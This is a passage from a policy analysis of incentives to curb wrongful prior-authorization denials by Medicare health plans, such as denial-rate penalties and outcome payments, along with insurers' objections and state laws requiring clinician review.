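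| Plan's gain from refusing | $1,000 | −$500 |

The drawback is that Medicare would pay half of any waste the plan failed to prevent. The plan would also gain less from programmes that keep patients out of hospital.

Medicare could also base part of a plan's quality-linked pay on its audited rate of wrongful denials. Suppose a plan with $1 billion in revenue gains $9 million a year from 2,000 wrongful denials. If the plan would lose 1% of its revenue, or $10 million, at that rate of wrongful denials, the loss would outweigh the gain. A sliding scale would be safer than a single cut-off, because a plan far from the cut-off would have little reason to improve.

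Outcome payments would depend on how well patients recover, for example whether they can walk and wash 90 days after leaving hospital. Suppose a patient loses a $20,000 benefit when her payer refuses care she is certain to need, and the payer bears a tenth of that loss but still gains $3,000 overall. Refusal would become unprofitable if the payer also lost an outcome payment of more than $3,000 when she did not recover. Outcome payments could also protect patients whose doctors never requested the care, which a fine on denials can't do. But outcomes depend on much besides coverage, and a plan could raise its score by avoiding frail patients. Medicare would need to adjust carefully for patients' condition and have someone other than the plan measure their recovery.

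An estimated charge for wrongful denials looks like the best place to start, because it targets the harm directly without reducing the savings from correct denials. Shared risk would lower the charge needed. Outcome payments are more ambitious and would need a trial first.

### Insurers' objections

Insurers argue that rules like these will raise premiums, since prior authorization is one of their main tools for controlling costs. A rule requiring proper review still allows correct denials, and ten minutes of a clinician's time costs about $25 at the rate used earlier. Banning prior authorization for a service could cost more. In 2026 Massachusetts ended it for services including in-network physical therapy, partly because insurers approved most of the requests. But use of these services may grow by more than the old denial rate suggests, because some doctors may have stopped requesting them,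 as in the drug study by Brot and colleagues.

Clinician review could cause delays when specialists are scarce, but most of the state laws require it only for denials, so software can still approve clear cases immediately. Georgia's law expressly permits AI to automate other parts of the process. In a 2025 KFF poll, 24% of insured adults said they had faced a delay by their insurer in the previous two years, so delays were common before most of these laws existed.

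Plans also point to the oversight they already face, including CMS audits, independent appeals, state regulators and quality ratings. These catch errors, especially for patients who appeal, but none routinely estimates how many unappealed denials are wrongful. A regulator would need that figure to judge whether existing oversight is enough.

A national insurer also has to produce a certification for Alabama, quarterly figures for Maryland and notices for Utah. KFF acknowledges that a single federal standard could be simpler for the public to understand, but warns that enforcement could be lax. An insurer can already use one review process that meets the strictest state's rules on denials. Separate reports are harder to avoid, but Congress or state regulators could reduce that burden by setting a common format without weakening the limits on denials.
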